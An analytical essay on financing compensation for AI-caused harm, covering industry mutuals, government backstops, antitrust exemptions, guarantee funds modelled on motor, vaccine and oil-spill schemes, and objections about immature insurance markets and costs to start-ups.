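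With many more members, these pools would resemble shipowners' clubs more closely than a group of five frontier developers could. However, they would leave out a lot of AI use, including that of the refrigeration company, which belongs to none of the three industries. Separate pools would also fail to spread the risk if companies in all three industries used the same few models, because one flaw could produce claims on every pool at once.

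Developers could also raise the money in advance by issuing catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends. Investors in such a bond put money into a trust and earn interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Victims would not have to collect from developers already in trouble. But investors would want a high return, and the bond would have to define the disaster precisely enough to settle whether it had happened.

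### The government's layer

The five developers might be able to pay $1.4 billion each. If one of them caused a $50 billion disaster, each would owe $9.8 billion after the private insurance, and some could not pay. Any pool therefore needs a limit, and the law has to specify in advance what the government will do about losses above it.

For the very worst accidents, the Price-Anderson Act relies on a promise by Congress to act, which costs reactor owners nothing and so gives them no reason to reduce the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government instead provide compulsory cover to developers and charge them fees based on risk. If one company had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, a fair fee would be $50 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the company $25 million a year.

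Nobody has the data to calculate such a probability, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, on the theory that people who hold an opinion expect others to underestimate how widespread it is. This could reveal what developers' engineers privately believe. But it assumes that the experts do not coordinate their answers, and the developers would all pay lower fees if they coordinated.

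### Would members police one another?

Most of these proposals rest on the hope that a company will try to prevent its competitors' accidents if it has to pay for them. Reddy argues that this happened in nuclear power. He argues that retrospective premiums gave reactor owners strong reasons to monitor each other, and that the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly because someone else's negligence could cost them money.

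INPO seems to have worked. It inspects power stations and spreads good practice, and the mutual that insures reactor owners' property requires them to join INPO. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. It took the unusual step of sharing them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

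It is less clear that retrospective premiums were the reason. Owners had been liable for them since 1975 but did not found INPO until 1979, after Three Mile Island. They could then owe at most $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the cost of a power station. They had much more to lose if the public turned against nuclear power or the government closed their plants. Trout likewise attributes the success of self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action, as well as to sharing risks through a mutual.

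AI developers would at least have more money at stake. In the five-company pool, a competitor's $8 billion accident costs each of the others $1.4 billion. If such an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, halving that chance would save each competitor an average of $7 million a year. But if the inspections needed to do this cost $20 million a year, no competitor would pay for them alone, even though the four together would save $28 million. Each would prefer to let the others pay. A mutual solves this problem by charging all its members for inspections. Trout has also argued that a single insurer would have more reason to pay for safety research. Friedman's plan leaves companies to make such arrangements voluntarily, and they might not manage it.

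Rivalry is a more serious difficulty. Most American electric utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor was not visiting a competitor. An AI developer would be reluctant to show a rival how it trains its models. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and forbid them to share what they learn, but these inspectors would probably come from the same few companies and might want to return to them.

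A member might also demand inspections to delay a competitor. If holding up a rival's new model for a month would bring company A $200 million in extra sales, company A would have reason to ask for another round of tests even if the model was safe. Members might instead agree to be lenient with each other. In a pool of only five companies, a director who votes to discipline one company today can expect that company to vote on his own next year. Expelling a member would also remove a fifth of the pool's money. Independent directors and a regulator that can impose its own rules would help with both problems, as the threat of government action did in nuclear power.

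### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on safety standards and insurance prices may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a mutual that decided which AI models were too dangerous to insure would influence what its members could sell.

Afroze wants legislators to give AI pools qualified immunity from antitrust claims, and says shipowners' clubs have long had such protection. But that protection has been conditional in Europe, where the European Commission investigated the clubs' agreements in the 1990s and let them continue only after the clubs changed them.

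In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 already exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. To decide whether a practice qualifies, courts consider whether it spreads policyholders' risk, is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and is limited to companies in the insurance industry. A state-licensed AI mutual could therefore probably set premiums and collect claims data under this exemption.

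It is harder to predict how a court would treat a rule that members must run certain tests before releasing a model. The rule would be a condition of insurance, but it would also affect how members compete. If the exemption did not apply, the court would normally weigh the rule's benefits against its harm to competition, so the developers might still win. A separate agreement among them to delay their next models would almost certainly fall outside the exemption, because a delay does not spread risk.

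The exception for boycotts becomes important if insurance is compulsory and only one mutual sells it, because a developer that the mutual rejected would have to stop work. In 1993, the Supreme Court interpreted the exception narrowly. Insurers are not boycotting a customer just because they jointly refuse to offer cover except on certain terms, but they may be if they also withhold unrelated business to force the customer to accept those terms. A mutual could therefore more easily defend refusing a developer that had failed a safety test than punishing one for cutting its prices.

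Developers have reason to be cautious about setting shared limits through a mutual. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Two months later, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limit the development of increasingly powerful models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*). A mutual could enforce such a limit by refusing to insure any model above it. The subscribers could then cite a written rule instead of public statements. The developers would argue that insurers routinely refuse risks they consider too dangerous.

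A statute authorising the pool would protect its members better than the existing exemption. Congress could grant immunity for sharing safety data and setting conditions of cover, but not for agreements on the price of AI services. A state could also protect the pool to some extent, because courts exempt private conduct from federal antitrust law when a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it. Approving every rule the members proposed would not count as active supervision, so the state would need its own AI experts.

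## Compensation funds for victims whom no insurer pays

An industry pool pays only for accidents its members cause, and an insurer pays only under policies it has sold, so even a well-drafted duty to insure leaves some victims with nothing. The table lists five ways this can happen, assuming the law required the refrigeration company to carry $10 million of cover.

| Gap | How it could arise in the refrigeration case | Fund that would fill it |
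|---|---|---|
| No policy | The company let its policy lapse | A guarantee fund that pays what the missing policy would have paid |
| No known operator | Someone else's agent, which nobody can trace, broke in and shut off the cooling | A guarantee fund that investigates claims itself |
| Insolvency | The company's insurer goes bankrupt | A scheme in which other insurers pay the failed insurer's claims |
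| Loss above the limit | The policy pays $10 million of the $50 million | A much larger fund that pays once the insurance runs out |
| No liability | A court finds that the company was careful | A fund that pays without proof of fault |

A single fund would struggle to do all of this. If an operator broke the law by not insuring, the fund should try to recover its money from that operator, but it has nobody to pursue after an accident that was nobody's fault. A fund for victims of uninsured operators can use a yearly levy to pay a steady flow of claims, while a fund for losses above the limit might pay nothing for twenty years and then need billions.

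Existing schemes for insolvent insurers would not fit AI well. American states make the surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims, usually up to $300,000 or $500,000 per claim, while Britain's scheme pays claims under compulsory policies in full. The American schemes nearly always leave out surplus lines insurers, which would probably sell much of the cover for frontier AI. Self-insured developers would need a separate arrangement, like the Californian fund in which self-insured employers pay the injured workers of any that go bankrupt.

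The international fund for oil spills may be the best model for losses above the limit. It raises money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, and adds to what the shipowner pays, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR per spill. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums serve a similar purpose.

### Britain's fund for victims of uninsured drivers

EU law required member states to have a guarantee fund for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Britain complied through agreements between the government and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, as Marson and Ferris explain in *The Uninsured Drivers' Agreement 2015 as a Legitimate Source of Authority*. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to the bureau and pay a levy based on its premiums, according to i-law.

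The Motor Insurers' Bureau sets the levy each year to cover the payments it expects to make. Its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* puts the amount called in 2024 at £506.6 million, or about £12 for each of the 42 million policies in its database. Insured motorists presumably pay most of this through their premiums.

A victim of an uninsured driver still has to show that the driver was liable. Under the Motor Insurers' Bureau's *2015 Uninsured Drivers Agreement* (2015), the bureau pays a judgment that the driver has not paid in full within seven days. If an insurer covers the car but not the person who was driving it, that insurer usually handles the claim instead. After a hit-and-run there is no driver to sue, so the bureau investigates and decides on an award itself.

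The main exception is for passengers who knew, or ought to have known, that the driver was uninsured. Courts interpret "ought to have known" narrowly, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Uninsured drivers and the Motor Insurers' Bureau*. The agreement on untraced drivers also excludes property claims of £400 or less, as Keoghs' *Motor insurance update* notes.

In 2024 the bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 people and paid them over £400 million. It cut the average time to settle a claim from 320 days to 271. It recovered only £17.8 million, less than 5% of what it paid out, and that figure includes money from its foreign counterparts as well as uninsured drivers.

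The bureau has had more success in reducing the number of uninsured drivers. It runs a national database of motor policies, answers roadside enquiries from police and pays for some police operations. In 2024 it helped send 961,844 letters to people who appeared to be uninsured, and 627,053 recipients then corrected their insurance status. Yearly claims involving uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 in 2004 to around 9,000, according to the Motor Insurers' Bureau's *Business Plan 2026*, although progress has stalled recently.

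An AI guarantee fund could copy this arrangement. Its members would have a reason to help the regulator find uninsured operators, because they would pay for those operators' accidents. But unless the law creates an equivalent of the number plate for AI agents, these operators would be harder to find than uninsured drivers, whose plates the police can look up.

The bureau is already asking the government to ensure that victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles can receive compensation, and to let the bureau recover the cost from the manufacturer when the vehicle was at fault. Without that right of recovery, ordinary motorists would pay for the manufacturers' mistakes.

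### The American vaccine programme

The US vaccine injury programme pays victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax into a trust fund. The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so it is 75 cents for a flu vaccine and $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

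An injured person files a claim against the government in a federal court, where a judicial officer called a special master decides it. The injury must normally have lasted more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. The claimant must file within three years of the first symptom, or within two years of a death.

Causation is the hardest issue, and Congress simplified it with a table of injuries and time limits. If someone goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For an injury not in the table, the claimant must show that the vaccine probably caused it.

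The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings without a fixed cap, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress has not raised these sums since 1986. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyers, even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable.

Victims must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for any substantial sum. They can reject the outcome and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a defect in a vaccine's design. The fund takes over the legal rights of the people it pays, but these restrictions make those rights worth little.

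By 2025 the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program had paid about $5 billion on roughly 12,000 successful claims. In recent years, around one claim has succeeded for every million doses. The programme has kept manufacturers in business, but many claims take years, partly because the law allows only eight special masters to decide them.

The US vaccine injury compensation programme can relieve manufacturers of most lawsuits without making vaccines much more dangerous, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve each vaccine and can take it off the market. Most AI systems need no such approval. A no-fault fund that replaced liability for AI would therefore remove one of the few pressures on developers to be careful.

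### Karnow's registry for software agents

The technology lawyer Karnow (1996) made the earliest detailed proposal for AI in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. He expected networks of agents from many programmers to cause accidents that nobody could foresee. To hold someone liable, a court looks for a "proximate cause", a cause close enough to the harm to justify blaming the person behind it. Karnow thought this search would be hopeless when hundreds of programs had contributed.

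His "Turing Registry" would work in four steps:

1. A developer submits an agent for testing. The registry examines which decisions the agent can make alone, how well it responds to remote instructions and how quickly it can shut itself down.
2. The registry sets a premium, which rises with the agent's intelligence and is especially high if the agent could interact with something like a power grid.
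3. Once the developer has paid, the registry puts an encrypted certificate in the agent. Airlines, hotels and other businesses admit only certified agents to their systems.
4. If a certified agent was in fact involved in causing damage, the registry pays, without looking for fault or a proximate cause.

In one of Karnow's examples, a travel agent program reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. The hotel would have to show only that a certified agent was involved, not which program made the mistake.

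The scheme doesn't need a law requiring developers to join, because an uncertified agent would have nowhere to work. That was a reasonable hope in 1996, but many agents now use websites through an ordinary browser, and a hotel may not know it is dealing with an agent.

Karnow recognised other limits. If an agent caused a power cut that harmed people who had never dealt with the registry, the registry might not be able to pay them. It would probably have to cap its payments or cover only immediate damage. Agents that rewrite their own code might also become impossible to match to their certificates. This matching problem is less serious for a hosted model, because the developer can record which version ran, but it remains for open-weight models that users have altered.

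### The Erdélyis' guarantee schemes

More recently, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) suggested "AI guarantee schemes" to compensate victims of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts generally hold people liable only for foreseeable harm, and some AI systems behave in ways that even their designers cannot predict. The paper presents the schemes as a second line of defence that would complement the courts, though people sometimes describe them as replacing liability.

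Erdélyi and Erdélyi modelled their proposed compensation funds on the schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. In the 2021 version of their paper, they favour compulsory membership, because otherwise the least reliable companies would be the keenest to join. Each sector, such as health care or finance, would have its own fund. AI companies would pay in advance according to their risk, and neither taxpayers nor users would contribute. Victims who accepted an award would give up their right to sue.

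The paper also discusses a fund that the legal scholar Tracy Pearl proposed in 2018 for people hurt by self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would finance it through a sales tax, and manufacturers that joined would have to share data and help improve designs. The fund would pay in full for injuries and deaths, but not for property damage.

The Erdélyis would also change the test for carelessness. Under a well-known formula, a company is careless if *P × L > B*, where *P* is the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss and *B* is the cost of preventing it. They would add the social benefits of AI, *U*, so that the company is careless only if *P × L > B + U*.

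Suppose the refrigeration agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $50 million loss, and a night technician who costs $90,000 would prevent it. The expected loss is $500,000, so a company that didn't hire the technician was careless. But if a court added the agent's social benefits, say $450,000 a year, to the technician's cost, the total would be $540,000. That exceeds the expected loss, so the company would escape liability. The guarantee scheme might not pay either, because it is mainly for unforeseeable harm and this accident was foreseeable. Counting the benefits seems mistaken in any case, since hiring the technician would not have reduced them.

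The proposal is also weak on catastrophes. It rests on the view that a crisis large enough to exhaust the schemes was a very remote possibility, so there was little need to collect more money afterwards. Anyone who takes a $50 billion AI disaster seriously would want the schemes to have the power to do so.

### What the European texts allow

The 2017 resolution on robots suggested a fund for uninsured machines. In 2020 the European Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme for gaps in insurance, but recital 22 of its draft regulation encouraged member states to set up their own special funds in two situations.

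A national fund could compensate victims when an accident harmed many people and their losses far exceeded the draft's ceilings. If a street-cleaning robot injured ten people with claims totaling €5 million and the operator owed only €2 million, the fund could pay the remaining €3 million. A fund could also compensate people harmed by a dangerous system that was uninsured because the Commission had not yet listed it as high-risk.

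The funds for mass accidents would exist only for a limited time. The recital required member states to publicise any fund and its conditions but did not specify who would pay for it. A government that created one after a disaster would have no levy to draw on, so taxpayers would probably have to fund it at first.

Article 8(3) of the draft instead required the operator to compensate victims if a hacker interfered with an unlisted system and could not be found or could not pay. That avoids the need for a fund only if the operator has enough money to pay them.

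The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also leaves such funds to member states. Article 8(5) covers victims who get nothing because nobody can be held liable under the directive, or because those liable are insolvent or no longer exist. For these victims, a country "may use existing national sectoral compensation schemes or establish new ones under national law", preferably schemes "not funded by public revenue". The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

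The word "may" means that a country is free to do nothing. Like the rest of the directive, the clause would not help the businesses that owned the spoiled goods. It could help a patient if the developer escaped liability because no scientist could have discovered the defect at the time. The product would still have been defective. The Erdélyis were worried about a harm close to this one.

### Levies that reward care

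A flat levy gives companies almost no reason to prevent accidents. Suppose 1,000 deployers share a fund's costs equally, and one of them could spend $50,000 a year on a precaution that would reduce claims by $80,000. The precaution would lower its own levy by only $80. Michigan's fuel-tank fund had this weakness, and leaks fell faster once private insurers began to base premiums on risk.

If the levy reflected each deployer's risk, the same company would save the full $80,000 and take the precaution. The vaccine programme began roughly this way. Its first taxes ranged from 6 cents a dose for a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus to $4.56 for one that also protected against whooping cough and had attracted many of the lawsuits. In 1997 Congress replaced them with the simpler flat rate. Risk-based levies are possible, but they need a record of claims. An AI fund could start with crude charges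 based on what each system controls and revise them as claims came in.

A fund can also recover its payments from whoever was at fault. The British bureau recovers little because it mostly pursues individuals, while an AI fund could often pursue a rich developer. The fund would be better at pursuing these claims than most victims, since it could employ engineers and bring many similar cases. But the Erdélyis point out that such claims require the slow and expensive inquiry into causes that a no-fault scheme is meant to avoid. The fund could pay victims first and investigate only the large losses.

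### Keeping operators insured

Guarantee funds may also weaken the duty to insure. If customers know that a fund will pay, they have less reason to ask an operator for its insurance certificate. The levy also makes insurance more expensive for operators that comply. Suppose operators each cause an average of $10,000 of damage a year. If a tenth of them are uninsured and the fund recovers nothing from them, the others pay about $11,100 each. If half are uninsured, the others pay $20,000 each, and more of them will be tempted to drop their insurance.

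In Britain the levy adds only about £12 to a policy, so this spiral has not started. But the fixed penalty for driving uninsured is only £300, about half the average premium, and the bureau wants to raise it to £1,200. Seizing the car is a stronger deterrent. Police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, according to TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026), though an estimated 300,000 are still on the road each day.

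An AI law could make uninsured operators repay the fund and stop using their systems until they had cover. It could also extend the rule on passengers to business customers, so that the fund would not pay those who knew that the operator was uninsured. A warehouse that never checked the register of policies would then bear its own loss, but the owners of the goods could still claim because they had not chosen the operator.

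### Proving that AI caused the harm

A fund that pays without proof of fault still has to decide whether AI caused the injury. If a doctor misses a tumour after an AI tool has marked the scan as clear, nobody can be sure that the doctor would have found it without the tool. Requiring strict proof of causation would defeat many genuine claims, but if the fund paid whenever AI had been used, it would also be paying for ordinary medical mistakes.

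A table like the one for vaccines would help with common accidents. For example, the law could presume that an agent was responsible if its log showed a command to stop a compressor and the goods spoiled within a day. For less familiar accidents, the fund could use a rule from the revised directive, under which a court presumes causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely.

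Making claims easier to prove attracts doubtful ones. More than 5,000 families sought compensation from the vaccine programme on the theory that vaccines had caused autism, which the special masters rejected in a series of test cases. Fraud is also a problem, especially when there is no known defendant to dispute the victim's account. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *£4 million dishonest claim dismissed following MIB investigation* describes a hit-and-run claim that failed after surveillance showed that the claimant's daily life was inconsistent with the claimed disabilities. An AI fund would need investigators who could detect forged logs.

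New Zealand avoids much of the problem by covering nearly all accidental injuries, whatever their cause. Someone hurt by a delivery robot there does not have to prove that its software failed. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme does not cover property damage, so owners of damaged goods would still have to go to court.

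## Objections: an immature market and barriers to entry

Funds and pools pay when insurance does not, but the most common objection to compulsory AI insurance is that insurers are not ready to sell it. The objection has four steps:

1. Insurers have too little data on losses from AI.
2. They therefore refuse to cover it or charge too much.
3. A duty to insure then works as a ban, or lets insurers decide who may operate.
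4. Start-ups, researchers and open-weight developers suffer most, because they can least afford the premiums or the alternatives.

The conclusion follows only if all four steps hold, and how well they hold depends on who has to insure and for how much.

### Too little data

Insurers often judge a new risk with a checklist that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces it to six criteria, starting with whether losses happen by chance and whether anyone can estimate their probability and size. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied nine criteria to generative AI. CSIS reports that AI failed three of them, had trouble with five and passed one. Two of the failures were the size of the largest possible loss and how much more customers know about their risks than insurers do. CSIS is inconsistent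 about the third, which it identifies as the average loss in one passage and the frequency of losses in another.

CSIS argues that nobody knows what an average loss is, citing claims that range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes both to AI confidently producing false content, but the settlement arose from how Anthropic had obtained and copied books. An insurer would price copyright claims and bad refund advice separately, so the range is less of an obstacle than it looks.

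A bigger problem is that insurers know so little about how their customers use AI. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in 2025, most answers were based on opinion because insurers collected little data on that use.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that AI is easier to test than a nuclear reactor because an insurer can cheaply hire people to attack a live system. This is a good answer for an agent with one job. An engineer could feed the refrigeration agent a false electricity price a thousand times and count how often it stopped the compressors. The answer is weaker for a general-purpose model, because testers can only test for dangers they have thought of.

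Claims data also become outdated quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago involve agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long. Cyber insurers had a similar problem in 2019 and 2020, when an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led them to double or triple many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount.

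Some of the uncertainty is legal, and legislatures can reduce it. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, argue that insurers cannot assess their exposure while it is unclear who is liable for AI. In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission added that fault rules make it hard for insurers to predict how much they can recover from other companies after paying a claim. However, *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025) warns that recent EU rules could make claims less foreseeable by adding doubts about law and causation.

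### Refusals and high prices

American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS, and more than 60 insurance groups filed such requests in 2026. Some insurers may never use the exclusions; AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. This count exaggerates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. A risk that belongs in one kind of policy can count as excluded under the other seven.

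Other observers think AI is already widely insured. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that ordinary cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior gives the example of malpractice insurance for doctors who use AI. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, expect worries about insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted".

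They are right about today's claims. But more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI or charge for it. Insurers can remove that cover at the next renewal, so a legislature could not safely base a duty to insure on it.

Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover with limits of up to $25 million or $50 million per customer, more than the $10 million the refrigeration company would need. But the company might still have trouble finding a policy, because some of this cover is only for companies that run their own models. The insurer AXA XL's AI extension, for example, excludes companies that use someone else's service.

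Frontier developers have a much larger shortfall. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks, but some proposals would require $1 billion or $2 billion. The second step of the objection is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for most deployers.

Price is a separate problem. Suppose the refrigeration company believes it has a 0.2% chance each year of a claim that uses up its whole $10 million policy. A fair premium would be $20,000. If the insurer cannot rule out a 2% chance, it may charge nearly $200,000. Faure and Li call this "insurer ambiguity".

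Weil, in AI Frontiers, sees the surcharge as an advantage because it rewards openness. This works when the customer has the information the insurer lacks, as the refrigeration company did with its alarms and logs. But no developer can tell an insurer exactly what the next generation of models will do, so even a fully open developer would still pay part of the surcharge.

Clearer liability may not make cover cheaper either. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* describes an argument that wider strict liability would substantially increase the cost of compensating injuries through insurance. Insurers might predict such claims more easily but have to pay more of them.

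### Satellites, cyberattacks and reactors

Weil also replies that insurers have covered new risks before they had a loss history, citing satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors. Insurers did cover all three this way, but they initially offered less cover than a large AI mandate would require.

The first satellite policy, in 1965, covered Intelsat's Early Bird against damage before launch. Insurers added cover for the launch a few years later. Most satellite insurance protects the owner's property, so the insurer can lose no more than the satellite's insured value, whereas an AI developer's liability to third parties has no natural limit.

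According to CSIS, cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and very low limits, and took about 20 years to become a mainstream product. Nobody had to buy it during that time. This history is good evidence that insurers will experiment with a new risk, but it doesn't show that they would have sold $1 billion policies in the first year if the law had required such coverage.

Nuclear reactors are the closest match to AI because their insurers covered liability for a possible catastrophe. Those insurers also seem to have judged the risk fairly well. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000.

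But reactor insurers had a great deal of help from the government. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, they took on only about a ninth of the possible payments, and the government promised the rest. CSIS overstates the market's failure when it writes that private insurers would not cover reactors at any price the utilities could afford. They did cover the first layer, which the government made possible by taking the next one.

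Weil's examples therefore support a duty to buy as much coverage as insurers are willing to sell, which is all he proposes for the "insurable layer". They do not support a duty to buy much more unless an insurance pool or a government backs the excess.

### When a duty becomes a ban

Compulsory insurance can stop an industry. Tankers need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS credits this with a steep fall in Iran's exports. Governments made that decision, but insurers could stop an AI developer from operating by declining its application.

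Faure and Li worry that if operators could meet their duty only by buying insurance, insurers would become "de facto licensors of AI". If no insurer covered a technology, nobody could use it, and the public would lose its benefits. They support compulsory financial security only if the activity could do serious damage, the people running it might be unable to pay for that damage, and enough cover is available. They criticise the European Parliament's 2020 draft for requiring insurance for every high-risk system. Software that selects job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act but is unlikely to bankrupt the company that uses it.

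They would also let companies use bonds, bank guarantees, their own reserves or a shared pool. They know of no international convention that accepts only insurance, and they point out that BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid enormous sums from its own funds. A frontier developer might do the same. Anthropic is reportedly paying at least part of its copyright settlement itself.

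The three conditions work well for ordinary accidents. The refrigeration company, for example, could do serious damage, could not pay for it, and might find a $10 million policy. But the conditions conflict for catastrophes, because as the possible loss grows, a developer is less likely to be able to pay for it and insurers are less likely to sell enough cover. A legislature that applied all three strictly would not require insurance against the accidents for which victims most need the money.

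Insurance requirements can take effect before insurers offer the coverage, as happened with hazardous waste in the United States in the 1980s. Federal law required the owners of disposal sites to insure or pass a financial test, but Lanahan (1988), in *Meeting the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, reported that commercial disposal firms could not buy the insurance. Companies with similar risks then began to form their own insurers, called risk retention groups, which Congress had made easier to form in 1986. These groups gave the industry a way around the shortage, though some were still raising capital in 1988.

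The trade body Insurance Europe opposed compulsory AI insurance in a position paper in January 2025. It argued that such duties work only in "mature and homogenous markets" with enough data, competition, reinsurance and willing insurers, and that AI has too many different uses to qualify. It also expected compulsory insurance to raise premiums and make policyholders less careful. Finding out who should be insured would be difficult, it said, because AI has no equivalent of the vehicle register. It wanted insurers to stay free to choose their markets and terms.

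A mandate would bring insurers customers, so their opposition deserves some weight. But they also benefit from being free to refuse customers and write their own exclusions, and compulsory schemes often restrict that freedom. The argument about variety applies mainly to a single rule for all AI. A rule for delivery robots, or for agents that control refrigeration, would cover a much more uniform group.

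Insurers made much the same objection to robot insurance in 2017 (EUbusiness, 2017). Law360's *EU Insurers Push Back On 'Premature' Mandatory AI Plans* reports that they also told the European Parliament there was too little data for its AI plans. Waiting may eventually solve this problem for deployers, because thousands of similar companies will produce a claims record. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their insurers will never have the large pool of customers that makes ordinary losses predictable.

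Weil accepts that some developers might not be able to afford the premium, and thinks this shows the system is working. That is true if the premium reflects the harm. At the prices insurers suggested to Trout, the invented developer from earlier would pay perhaps $80 million a year for a $1 billion policy, five times the $16 million the insurer expects to pay out. But the developer does an average of $75 million of damage a year, most of it above the policy's limit, so if it cannot afford $80 million, it probably should not be operating. The premium is close to the average damage only by coincidence, and a safer developer facing the same price could be driven out of the market for no good reason.

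### Allen's four remedies

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, does not propose compulsory insurance. His aim is to get insurers to sell more AI cover, and his four remedies would weaken the first two steps of the objection:

- **An incident database.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run it. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots have done under a NASA scheme since 1976. The law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.
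- **A working group on exclusions.** State and federal officials would advise on how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020.
- **A federal backstop.** Developers' own cover would pay first, then an industry pool, then the government.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Independent verification organisations would check AI systems against common standards, so that insurers could see what they were covering.

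The database is the best of these because it is cheap and would help whether or not insurance became compulsory. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can improve AI safety, want regulators to collect incident data. But the database would mostly record small, frequent failures, so it would help insurers price the risk from the refrigeration agent much more than the risk of a biological attack.

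A deadline for declarations would make some insurers exclude AI sooner. That would hurt their customers at first, but a company that knows it has no cover can look for it before an accident.

Allen argues that if the optimists are right about the market, the federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a developer that expects the government to pay for the largest losses has less reason to prevent them, even in years when no loss occurs. Allen himself cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme has made policyholders less careful, and for that reason prefers that industry money be used before public money. Trout and colleagues sketch such an arrangement, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

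The case for verifiers involves a conflict of interest, because Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS research. Allen answers Weil's criticism of verifiers by noting that the state bills license them and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules would prevent some abuses, but the developer would still choose and pay its verifier.

### Who would leave the market

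A broad duty would fall mainly on small firms. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that more than 95% of companies active in the EU's AI market were small or medium-sized. Firms in the smallest category made up over 80% of those in AI research and software development.

That alone does not make the duty unfair. Some small firms are profitable only because other people bear their risks, and it is efficient for those firms to close. Others are safe but cannot afford the fixed costs of getting insured. The table compares three firms, assuming that insurers know each firm's risk once they have assessed it, that an assessment costs $60,000 regardless of firm size, and that profit measures a firm's value to society.

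| Firm | Yearly profit before insurance | Average harm a year | Premium, including the assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky start-up | $200,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 | Closes, and society gains $100,000 |
| Safe start-up | $50,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 | Closes, and society loses $45,000 |
| Large company | $5 million | $500,000 | $560,000 | Stays |

The large company does a hundred times as much harm as the safe start-up but can easily afford the assessment. Waiving the assessment for small firms would not work, because the insurer needs it to tell the two start-ups apart. An industry body could pay for assessments from a levy based on revenue, or insurers could use a short standard test for common uses. New firms also have no track record, so they would probably pay the largest surcharge for ambiguity.

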